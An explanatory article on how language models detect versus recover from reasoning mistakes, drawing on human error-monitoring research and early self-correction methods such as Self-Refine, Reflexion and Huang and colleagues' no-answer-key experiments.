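# Detecting a reasoning mistake versus recovering from it in language models

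## Detection, correction and recovery defined

Error detection and error recovery are two abilities that researchers test in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Detection means judging that an answer or a line of reasoning contains a mistake. Recovery means reaching the right answer after a mistake has entered the reasoning. Much software asks a model to review its own work and keeps the result, which assumes that a model that can detect a mistake will also recover from it. Psychologists have studied error detection and correction in people since 1966. AI researchers began studying them in language models around 2022, with mixed results.

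Take a made-up problem. A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 20 pencils. How many remain? (The right answer is 168 − 20 = 148.) One model might write this:

> 14 × 12 = 158. Then 158 − 20 = 138. Wait, that is wrong. Let me redo the multiplication. 14 × 12 = 158, so 158 − 20 = 138. The answer is 138.

Another might write this:

> 14 × 12 = 158. Giving away 20 of the 168 pencils leaves 148. The answer is 148.

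The first model flagged a mistake, returned to the line containing it, and made the same mistake again. The second model wrote the same incorrect product and did not flag it, but still reached the correct answer.

A model that writes "Wait, that is wrong" without being asked has made a spontaneous detection. Detection is prompted when someone asks for it, as when Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, shows a model a question with its own solution and asks whether the solution is correct or incorrect. Localisation is the narrower task of identifying the first wrong step. Correction means replacing a mistake with the right step or answer. The first model detected its mistake and localised it, since it returned to the multiplication and not to the subtraction, but it failed to correct it.

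Li scores correction by the final answer alone, so a model that discards its solution and solves the problem again gets full credit without finding the mistake. This is a reasonable test, but it means a model can correct more errors than it detects, as one of Li's three models did.

Spontaneous detection is harder to score because reasoning models (models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer) often write "wait", sometimes after a real mistake and sometimes after a good step. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) counts a self-correction only where the solver recognises an error, and separates corrections that began with evidence of a mistake from those that began with suspicion alone.

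The second pencil solution is a recovery with no visible detection. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, call a recovery faithful if the model's text explicitly identifies the error and unfaithful if it doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses the name "restoration error" for a mistake that a later step corrects without acknowledgement. The text alone isn't enough to establish whether the model noticed the mistake. The model may have had 168 available all along and written 158 by accident, or it may have seen this problem in training and memorised 148. Memorisation is plausible because the only restoration errors found in the 2025 paper were on questions the models had probably seen before.

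Self-reevaluation is a model's re-examination of its own reasoning, covering detection and whatever the model does next. Intrinsic self-correction is the special case in which a model revises its answer without outside information about whether it was wrong. Psychologists would class both as metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides metacognition into monitoring (judging how the work is going) and control (changing course as a result). Detection and localisation are forms of monitoring, while correction also requires control.

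### How a model produces a reasoning trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Raschka, in *autoregressive text generation*, describes the loop: the model generates a token, adds it to the input, and repeats. In symbols, with $x$ for the question and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) gives the probability of a whole text $y$ as

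$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x).$$

The model conditions each new token on everything it has written so far, $y_{<t}$, including any false statements. In this kind of generation, the model cannot delete a mistake and can only write more text after it, so the mistake stays in the input even when a correction follows.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Reasoning models usually write it between two special markers, and the final answer follows the second. The model has the whole trace in its input when it writes that answer, but the answer can still differ from the trace's conclusion. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, show this with a thought injection, an experiment in which researchers place text in a model's trace and let the model continue from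 it. They inserted the line 3 + 4 = 6. The trace carried the error through to a conclusion of 20 dollars, but the model then gave the correct answer, 18.

How much damage an early mistake does depends on how heavily the later steps lean on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula. Let $q$ be the chance that a step fails when everything before it is right, and let $g$ be the strength with which earlier failures raise that chance. Then step $t$ fails with probability of about

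$$q(1+g)^{t-1}.$$

With invented values of $q$ = 1% and $g$ = 0.1, step 20 fails about 6% of the time. The formula is meant for intuition, and its parameters were not fitted to data. It also treats the effect of a mistake as permanent, so it leaves out recovery. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a study of a small reasoning model on competition mathematics, found that errors often emerge early and grow through steps that each look coherent, but that the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the same intermediate state.

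### The accounting of one round

Suppose a model answers a batch of questions, reviews each answer once, and either keeps or replaces it. Five numbers then determine its new accuracy:

- $a$, the initial accuracy
- $h$, the share of wrong answers that the model flags as wrong
- $f$, the share of right answers that it flags as wrong
- $c$, the share of flagged wrong answers that it repairs
- $b$, the share of flagged right answers that it breaks

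$$\text{new accuracy} = a + (1-a)hc - afb$$

The middle term counts wrong answers that the model detects and corrects, and the last term counts correct answers that it wrongly flags and replaces with incorrect ones. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same identity with different symbols.

Wrong answers can also come right with no flag at all. If $s$ is the share of unflagged wrong answers that do so, the identity gains a term, $(1-a)(1-h)s$. This is not a purely theoretical addition: Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, watched a model change 27% of the wrong answers that it had just endorsed, though not always for the better. (Strictly there should be a matching loss for right answers that change without a flag. The identity assumes that a model leaves those alone.)

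In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 problems and gets 70 right, so $a$ = 0.70. It flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It repairs a quarter of the wrong answers it flags and breaks half of the right ones it flags. The example assumes that $s$ is zero. The model therefore flags 24 of the 30 wrong answers and repairs 6. It also flags 7 of the 70 right answers and breaks 3.5 on average. The review adds a net 2.5 right answers. The table varies one rate at a time.

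| Case | h | c | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.80 | 0.25 | 6.0 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| Weaker repair | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| Every wrong answer flagged | 1.00 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 3.5 | +4.0 |
| Repair doubled | 0.80 | 0.50 | 12.0 | 3.5 | +8.5 |

With weaker repair, the model spots as many mistakes as before, but the review now does harm. Flagging every wrong answer adds only 1.5 to the net. Even with perfect detection, where the model also stopped flagging right answers, the net would be +7.5, which is less than doubled repair achieves with the original detection.

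Detection can matter more than repair. The two enter the identity as a product, $hc$, so doubling either one has the same effect on the gain. Repair matters more in this example because $h$ started at 0.80 and had little room to rise. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity for error rates in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* and report the opposite case. Their checker compares a model's chemical claims with databases and returns the correct value with each flag. Repair then succeeds 80 to 97% of the time, and detection determines how much the model gains. Because the checker is outside help, this is not intrinsic self-correction.

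The starting accuracy matters as well. Keep every rate in the starting example but let the model begin with 90 right answers. It repairs 2 of its 10 wrong answers, breaks 4.5 of its 90 right ones, and loses 2.5 overall. A better model has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct work to spoil. Leaving silent repairs aside, a review pays only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{ab}{(1-a)c},$$

which is the break-even condition that Chen and colleagues give. In the example $h/f$ is 8. The right-hand side is about 4.7 at 70% accuracy and 18 at 90%. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) reaches a similar threshold for answers made up of several required facts, and draws the moral that "an error alone does not make repair worthwhile".

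More rounds do not get around this. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, consider a loop in which each round turns a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers right and a share $\beta$ of right answers wrong. If those shares stay fixed, accuracy drifts towards $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ from whichever side it starts on. Here $\alpha = hc$ = 0.20 and $\beta = fb$ = 0.05, which puts the resting point at 80%. The model that began at 70% climbs towards it and the one that began at 90% sinks. (In practice the shares probably won't stay fixed, since the easy mistakes should go first.)

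Published figures often combine some of these rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a confidence level, the share of right answers that stay right, and a critique score, the share of wrong answers that become right. In the notation above, the confidence level is $1 - fb$ and the critique score is $hc + (1-h)s$. With no silent repairs, a model that flags 80% of its mistakes and repairs 25% of those has a critique score of 0.20, and so does a model that flags 25% and repairs 80% of those. The critique score therefore doesn't show whether a model needs help with flagging mistakes or with repairing them.

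Papers calculate the repair rate differently. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) divides the number of repaired answers by all initially wrong answers, while Chen and colleagues divide it by only the wrong answers that triggered a revision. The model in the starting example repairs 20% of its mistakes by the first measure and 25% by the second.

Formatting problems can also look like self-correction. Grading software marks an answer wrong if it cannot find it in the model's text. If a model runs out of space on its first attempt and finishes on its second, the software records a self-correction, though the model may have been heading for the same answer the first time. Chen and colleagues separated these formatting effects from real changes of answer. Across the 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful rate of unreadable answers, formatting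 accounted for more of the apparent self-correction than changed answers did.

### AUROC and d′

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no. The score might be the model's stated confidence, or the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as "this answer is wrong" from a model's internal activations. A threshold turns the score into flags. Lowering the threshold flags more wrong answers and more right ones, so $h$ and $f$ rise together.

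AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the score without fixing a threshold. The curve plots $h$ against $f$ for every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines the measure the same way for medicine, with patients in place of answers. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

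What AUROC leaves out is where the threshold sits. As Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out, two models with identical AUROC can have very different thresholds, and they then need different remedies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements under uncertainty, keeps the two things apart. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the typical evidence for a wrong answer and the typical evidence for a right one, in units of their spread. The criterion is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which in the letters used here are

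$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(h) + z(f)\,].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 0.5 at zero. The criterion is usually written $c$, but it is $k$ here because $c$ is already the repair rate. A positive $k$ means a bias towards saying "correct" rather than flagging an error. The formulas assume that the evidence for wrong and for right answers has equal spread. Cacioli found unequal spread in all 42 conditions tested, so a d′ computed from a single pair of rates is an approximation.

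The accuracy of the model's verdicts does not show any of this. A model that approves everything it has written gives the correct verdict on 70 of the 100 invented problems, even though it cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Dong and colleagues describe a real case from a related task, deciding when to call a software tool. Two models had nearly equal accuracy, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. Kumaran and colleagues report that models can be strongly biased towards "correct" when they judge their own answers. This bias appears as a negative criterion in their results because they treat "correct" as the signal to be detected.

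The bias affects how many right answers the model gains or loses by checking. The model in the starting example has a d′ of about 2.1 and a net gain of 2.5 answers. With d′ and the repair and breakage rates held fixed, a stricter threshold that flags only half of the wrong answers flags under 2% of the right ones and raises the net gain to about 3.2. A looser threshold that flags 95% of the wrong answers also flags about 32% of the right ones. The model then repairs 7 answers and breaks 11, leaving it with about 4 fewer right answers than if it had never checked.

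## How people detect and correct their own errors, 1966 to 2026

In 1966, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began publishing on how people correct their own errors in choice reaction tasks. In a typical task, a person sees a blue or yellow light and presses a left or right button as fast as possible. At that speed, people sometimes press the wrong button. When Rabbitt asked them to correct these errors, they could correct most of them, although the display didn't show that they had made a mistake. Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, put the figure at more than 95%.

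The corrections were also faster than ordinary correct responses, according to Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020) in *Errors and Action Monitoring*. In a later experiment they cite, people took 382 milliseconds on average to press the right button after the signal, but only 179 to correct a wrong press. That is hardly enough time to have processed the signal again from the start.

Rabbitt proposed that the brain keeps processing the light after the finger has moved. He compared a decision to a committee vote in which the early votes can favour the wrong side, but "as subsequent votes come in, a more accurate consensus will accumulate". Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe two results that fit this account. People noticed fewer of their errors when the signal was very brief, or when the next signal followed soon after the response.

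The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions, makes the idea precise. Let $v$ be the evidence so far, positive if it favours the correct button. Each new sample adds a small push $\delta$ towards the correct answer, plus random noise:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \delta + \text{noise}.$$

The person responds when the evidence $v$ reaches $\theta$ (the correct button) or $-\theta$ (the wrong one). An error happens when noise pushes $v$ down to $-\theta$. The noise averages zero, so after $n$ more samples the expected evidence is $-\theta + n\delta$. It returns to zero after $\theta/\delta$ samples and reaches the correct threshold after $2\theta/\delta$, which are 20 and 40 samples for the invented values $\theta$ = 10 and $\delta$ = 0.5. After a correct press, further evidence mostly confirms the choice, so people should change their minds from wrong to right more often than the reverse.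 Yeung and Summerfield cite an experiment that found this. People moved a handle towards one of two targets and sometimes swerved to the other, usually the correct one, even though the stimulus had vanished when the movement began.

In this model, detection is a by-product of correction, because a person notices an error once the correcting evidence crosses a further threshold. Yeung and Summerfield doubt that this explanation is enough, partly on behavioural evidence. Some of the corrections in Rabbitt's work came within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and people sometimes made them after being told not to. Reporting an error was slower and voluntary. A distracting task disrupted reporting more easily than correction, and reporting declined more with age.

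### The error-related negativity and the error positivity

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two voltage changes after an error. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative wave over the front and centre of the head that peaks about 50 milliseconds after the wrong response. The error positivity (Pe) is a positive wave further back, between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the response. The ERN begins before the finger has finished pressing the button, so the brain registers a problem before the error is complete, though Vidal and colleagues caution that the person may not yet be aware of it.

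Yeung and Summerfield link the ERN to fast correction and the Pe to awareness. Their clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people had to look away from a target that appeared suddenly. People corrected all their wrong glances but noticed only half of them. The ERN was the same size for noticed and unnoticed errors, while the Pe appeared reliably only for noticed ones. In another experiment, researchers paid people to report errors either freely or cautiously. The reports were consistent with people applying a threshold to a continuous scale of confidence, much like the criterion in signal detection theory. They varied with the size of the Pe but not the ERN.

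Awareness of an error may build up from the ERN's early signal, in which case an error without an ERN should go unnoticed. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. Participants identified a central letter among distracting letters by pressing one of three keys. On a third of trials, a mask appeared instead of the central letter. Participants knew that the key for the distracting letters was always wrong, so they could tell that pressing it was an error without knowing which key was right.

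Of 33 participants, 21 reported these errors reliably. They caught about 82% of them, close to the 84% they caught when the central letter was visible. Their recordings showed a clear Pe and no significant ERN.

This makes it likely that awareness can arise without the ERN, but the evidence has weaknesses. The main analysis left out the 12 people who rarely reported such errors. A direct test of whether the two waves responded differently to the conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The ERN difference was also close to zero only when errors were compared with correct trials that showed the letter briefly. It was significant when they were compared with correct trials that had a longer display, which Dumsky and colleagues attribute to differences between the two sets of correct trials.

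The behavioural result doesn't depend on any of this. People knew they had pressed a wrong key even though they had no way to work out a right one.

### Corrections that people do not report

People sometimes begin to press the wrong button but stop in time. The muscle of the wrong thumb twitches too weakly to press the button, and then the other thumb presses the correct one. Researchers call this a partial error. An observer sees only the correct response, but electrodes over the muscles record the twitch.

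Rochet and colleagues asked 18 students to respond to coloured lights and then rate, on a six-point scale, how sure they were that they had just made a partial error. The students reported about 32% of their partial errors, excluding trials with uncertain ratings, and reported one on 1.6% of trials that had none. The low rate of false alarms means that the reports were not guesses. It also suggests that the students wanted to be fairly sure before reporting a partial error, and they may have faintly felt some of the twitches they did not report.

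People noticed partial errors more often when the twitch was larger and when the correction was slower. The correct thumb's muscle became active 146 milliseconds after the wrong one when people noticed the error and 127 milliseconds after when they didn't. Rochet and colleagues suggest that people may miss an error because they correct it quickly, which interrupts the build-up of evidence that would have made them aware of it.

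Muscle recordings can also show why one group makes more errors than another. Vidal and colleagues define a correction ratio, the number of partial errors divided by all wrong activations, including those that became full errors. In one experiment, children aged 8 or 12 made errors on 9.7% of trials and young adults on 3.5%, but their correction ratios were 0.76 and 0.74. The children started more wrong responses but stopped about the same share of them. In contrast, patients with Parkinson's disease made more errors on dopamine medication than off it entirely because they stopped fewer of their wrong responses.

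In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) looked for corrections that people make without noticing while typing. To correct a typing error, a person must stop, press backspace, choose another letter and resume at the right place. Volunteers heard words of seven or eight letters and had 1.8 seconds to type each one. They then said whether they had made an error, knowing that a corrected error still counted. In the first of two datasets, they failed to report 19% of the errors they had tried to correct.

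Some of those people might have pressed the wrong key when answering or misunderstood the question. For the second dataset, Pinet and Nozari had people type "yes" or "no" and added a separate question about whether they had tried to correct anything. The unreported share fell to 10%. When someone had used backspace but denied making an error, the program still asked the second question, and in 61% of those cases the person also denied correcting anything. These double denials made up about 6% of all correction attempts.

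People may have noticed some of the repairs they didn't report and then forgotten them. Pinet and Nozari reasoned that people remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten repairs should cluster in the middle of words. Instead, the share of unreported repairs was highest at the two ends. This test is indirect, and the reports were also unreliable in another way, since people claimed to have made corrections on 825 trials where they had not pressed backspace. The evidence that some repairs went unnoticed is still fairly good. Unreported repairs were faster than reported ones, and 23% of successful repairs went unreported, compared with 11% of failed ones.

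Pinet and Nozari propose that an error triggers an automatic swap to the next most active letter. If only one other letter is active, the swap is quick, usually correct, and finished before the person notices the error. If several letters compete, the choice takes longer, the person has time to notice, and the correction is more likely to fail. The number of competing letters would then affect both whether the correction succeeds and whether the person notices the error. The study did not include brain recordings, so they inferred this mechanism from keystrokes and participants' reports.

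### Errors that people notice but do not repair

The same typing data contain many errors that people noticed and left alone. These are the counts for the second dataset.

| | Reported the error | Did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to correct it | 3,423 | 394 |
| Did not try | 3,998 | 3,128 |

People tried to correct only 46% of the errors they reported. The deadline probably explains much of this, since a typist who noticed an error at the last moment had no time to fix it. The table also shows that people tried to correct only 11% of the errors they didn't report. Detection and correction were therefore far from independent in this task, although one can occur without the other.

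In *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020) asked people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, to name pictures. Without prompting, 64 participants detected about 40% of their naming errors on average. Their ability to detect errors was almost unrelated to their naming accuracy (a correlation of 0.03).

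Mandal and colleagues also found that people who spoke more fluently and did better on tests of mental control caught more errors of sound, while people who understood single words better caught more errors of meaning. They used brain scans to link poor detection to damage in the frontal lobe. They counted any attempt at self-correction as a detection and did not analyse whether the attempts succeeded, so the study gives no rate for detection without repair.

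Reasoning problems come closer to what language models do. In *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) used a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. They compared this with an easy version that gave the price of one item, so that the intuitive answer was correct. People who gave the intuitive wrong answer to the puzzle were less confident in it than in their answer to the easy version.

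De Neys and Glumicic (2008), in *Conflict Monitoring in Dual Process Theories of Thinking*, found something similar with problems that set a stereotype against statistics, such as guessing the job of someone who sounds like an engineer but comes from a group made up almost entirely of lawyers. People thinking aloud rarely mentioned the make-up of the group when they went with the stereotype. They still took longer over these problems than over ones where the stereotype and the statistics agreed, and they later remembered the group sizes better.

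These behavioural results suggest that people register a conflict and keep the intuitive answer anyway. But a drop in confidence doesn't amount to detecting the mistake, because someone who feels uneasy about the answer "10 cents" may not know which step to check.

### When people know where the error is

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, separated finding an error from fixing it by doing half of the finding for the reader. Shafto gave 24 younger and 24 older adults four passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors of spelling, grammar or meaning. In two passages the errors were unmarked. In the other two they were in bold italics. People missed 39% of the unmarked errors but gave a wrong correction for only 7% of the marked ones. (AI researchers have since run the same kind of comparison on language models.)

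The 7% understates how hard repair was. Overall accuracy on the marked passages was 83%, rather than the 93% that figure would suggest, which implies that people left about another 10% of the marked errors uncorrected. Marking still helped a great deal, since accuracy on the unmarked passages was 59%. It helped most with errors of meaning, which a reader can catch only by combining several words. Detection was clearly the harder part of this task. But most of the repairs were small, such as fixing a letter or replacing "never" with "always", and the readers had not made the errors themselves.

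Age affected error detection and correction differently depending on the task. Older adults found spelling errors as well as younger adults did but were worse at correcting them. In Rabbitt's button-pressing tasks, age impaired reporting an error more than correcting it. These findings are compatible because pressing the other button is nearly automatic, whereas correcting a spelling requires producing the right one from memory.

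Repair is much harder when the error is in an argument. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, asked 16 students at a selective Shanghai high school to think aloud while they checked flawed mathematical arguments. Eight were strong mathematicians and eight were average for the school. One exercise asked for the smallest value of $1/x + 2/y$ when $x$ and $y$ are positive and add up to 1. The flawed argument used two inequalities:

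$$1 = x + y \ge 2\sqrt{xy}, \qquad \frac{1}{x} + \frac{2}{y} \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{xy}}.$$

Both inequalities are true, and together they imply that the expression is at least $4\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.66. The left-hand one becomes an equality only when $x = y$, and the right-hand one only when $y = 2x$. No pair of positive numbers meets both conditions, so the expression never reaches $4\sqrt{2}$. The true minimum is $3 + 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.83, so an argument that gives $4\sqrt{2}$ as the minimum is wrong even if every calculation in it is correct.

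All eight strong students located the error and wrote a correct solution in both the minimum problem and an exercise about the range of a parameter. Five of the eight average students located the error in each exercise, but only two wrote a correct solution to the minimum problem and three to the other. Some of the rest tried and failed. A further exercise gave an argument for an obviously false conclusion, so everyone could tell that it contained an error, but only two of the average students found the bad step. One average student said in an interview, "I know it is wrong, but I cannot find where it is wrong."

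The recordings suggest why the strong students did better. One of them ignored the printed solution to the minimum problem, solved it by another method, saw that the answers differed, and found the faulty step in 75 seconds. An average student checked the solution line by line, found no arithmetic mistakes, remarked that it felt strange, checked again, and accepted it after 345 seconds. The strong student detected the error by first producing the right answer. When people detect errors this way, getting better at solving problems improves both detection and correction. Sixteen students are too few to give reliable rates, and thinking aloud can miss thoughts that people don't put into words, but the study is one of the few to score detection, localisation and correction separately on multi-step reasoning.

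### Two theories of self-monitoring

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as remembering a word or solving an equation. The meta level holds a rough model of how the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions down to the object level. Nelson and Narens developed this framework to study memory, and AI researchers now apply its division between monitoring and control to language models.

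In this framework, a student can detect an error and still fail to repair it. The student may notice a bad step and do nothing about it, which is a failure of control. Or the student may go back to the right step and try again but still not know how to do it, which is a failure at the object level.

After noticing an error, people usually respond more slowly on the next trial, but they don't always perform better. Researchers long attributed this slowing to caution, but Vidal and colleagues argue that distraction causes part of it, because people sometimes make more errors straight afterwards. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness with the novel speeded inference task* (Niessen, Wickert and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which awareness of an error was associated with slower responses but had no effect on accuracy.

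Nelson and Narens did not specify how the meta level could know that an answer is wrong if the object level believed it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, offered a mathematical answer. In their second-order model, one noisy reading of the evidence, $X_{\text{act}}$, drives the choice, and another, $X_{\text{conf}}$, drives the evaluation. The two are correlated but not identical. If $d$ is the correct answer and $a$ is the answer given, confidence is

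$$P(a = d \mid X_{\text{conf}},\, a).$$

The evaluation uses the choice itself as evidence, since a person who is usually right has some reason to trust what they just did.

Suppose that the correct answer is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and that each reading equals the correct answer plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A person who answers +1 whenever $X_{\text{act}}$ is positive will be right about 84% of the time. Say that the person answers +1, and then $X_{\text{conf}}$ comes out at −1.5. The odds that +1 was correct are

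$$\frac{0.84}{0.16} \times e^{-3} \approx 0.26,$$

which is a confidence of about 21%. The person now believes that the answer was probably wrong. If both readings had been the same, this could not have happened. The reading that produced the answer +1 was positive, and a positive reading always favours +1. Confidence could have fallen towards 50% but never below it, so the person could have been unsure but could not have concluded that the answer was an error.

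The two readings can differ because some evidence arrives late, as in Rabbitt's committee, or because they come from separate brain processes. Either way, the more noise they share, the fewer errors an evaluation can catch. The example is also a limited guide to reasoning because it has only two possible answers, so knowing that one is wrong identifies the other as right. In the three-key task of Dumsky and colleagues, knowing that one answer is wrong no longer identifies the right one, and in a mathematics problem with no list of possible answers, it doesn't even narrow the choice to a few.

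### How far the human evidence applies to language models

Most of these experiments used decisions that take less than a second. Errors in such tasks are mainly slips, in which the person knows which button goes with the blue light but presses too soon. Yeung and Summerfield note that people usually know when they have made such a slip, but that on difficult perceptual judgements they are rarely certain of an error, however long they have. A language model that gets a proof wrong may be more like Luo's average students than like someone who pressed the wrong button. We can therefore infer little about models from the 95% figure for self-correction. Yeung and Summerfield also doubt that theories built on single, discrete decisions will extend to long sequences of human action.

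The mechanism may partly carry over to language models. A person keeps processing the light after pressing the wrong button. A language model can also use the question again after writing a wrong step, but the wrong step stays in its input. Many of Luo's average students had a similar problem, because they followed the printed argument and checked it on its own terms. Whether a language model has anything like a second, partly separate reading of its own answer is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test Fleming and Daw's model in language models.

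The recoveries that Yee and colleagues call unfaithful are a clear counterpart to people's unreported corrections. The human studies had an independent record of what happened, either a muscle twitch or a press of the backspace key, but a reasoning trace provides no such record. Although the human findings about awareness do not show that a model is aware of anything, they do show that reporting an error is separate from registering it and has its own threshold. A missing report is therefore poor evidence that nothing registered the error.

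Whether detection or repair was harder depended heavily on the task. Shafto's readers could usually fix errors once they were shown them, but Luo's average students often could not fix the errors they found. The difference probably lies in how much work a repair takes, which for a language model could range from changing one digit to finding a new proof.

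## Early self-correction methods, 2022 to 2024, and the claim that detection was the weak step

Early self-correction methods were based on the assumption that a language model can recognise a mistake more easily than it can avoid making one. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption to Saunders and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a model to critique and revise its own summaries. If the assumption held, a model could improve its own answers without help from people or other software.

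### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the idea into a loop that needs one model, three prompts and no extra training. The first prompt asks for an answer, $y_0$, to a question $x$. The second gives the model its own answer and asks for feedback, $r_0$. The third asks for a revised answer that takes the feedback into account. Each revision prompt includes the whole history, so with $M$ for the model, round $t$ produces

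$$y_{t+1} = M(x,\, y_0,\, r_0,\, \dots,\, y_t,\, r_t).$$

The loop runs for up to four rounds, or until the feedback contains no more suggested changes. In one example, a program added the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. The model's feedback was that this was slow, with the formula $n(n+1)/2$ as a suggested replacement. The revised program used the formula.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The gains were especially large on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. In a dialogue task, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its original ones 74.6% of the time.

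Self-correction improved scores on grade-school mathematics by at most 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good". The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. This was early evidence that models' difficulty in detecting mistakes limited their ability to correct them.

Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases, from mathematics and code optimisation, in which the self-correction loop had failed. In 33% the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it suggested an inappropriate fix, and in 6% the model applied a good suggestion incorrectly. They classed the first two groups as bad feedback. But a model that suggests the wrong fix has failed at correction, even if this happens in the feedback step. If the second group is counted with the third, about two-thirds of the failures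 were in correction.

*Reflexion* (2023) applied a similar loop to agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The signal that the attempt failed comes from outside the model. In programming tasks it comes from running the code, and in one question-answering test it comes from comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

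### Revising without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that both Reflexion and a related method, RCI, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the notation of the first section, using the correct answers this way sets $h$ to 1 and $f$ to 0.

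Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of revision loop with and without the answer key. They used GSM8K (grade-school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, here answered from memory). The table gives accuracy in per cent after up to two rounds of revision.

| Model | Test | First answer | Revised with key | Revised without key |
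|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

All the gains from self-correction disappeared without the answer key. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than the reverse.

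The harm from revision depended on the model and the prompt. The mathematics prompt for GPT-3.5 included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In signal detection terms, such a prompt lowers the threshold for flagging an error, regardless of how well the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points on GSM8K, or one to three questions out of 200. Llama-2 still lost at least 20 points with each of three wordings. The evidence that revision didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt.

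Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They inferred this from changes in the answers, since they did not score the models' verdicts separately. Their results with the answer key also provide some evidence about repair. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.1% of GSM8K questions wrong and recovered 8.4 points, fixing about 35% of its mistakes after being told about every one. On HotpotQA, it fixed 3 of 74 wrong answers. It fixed 57% on CommonSenseQA, but those questions have five options each, so guessing among the remaining options each time an answer was marked wrong would fix half of them, on average, in two rounds.

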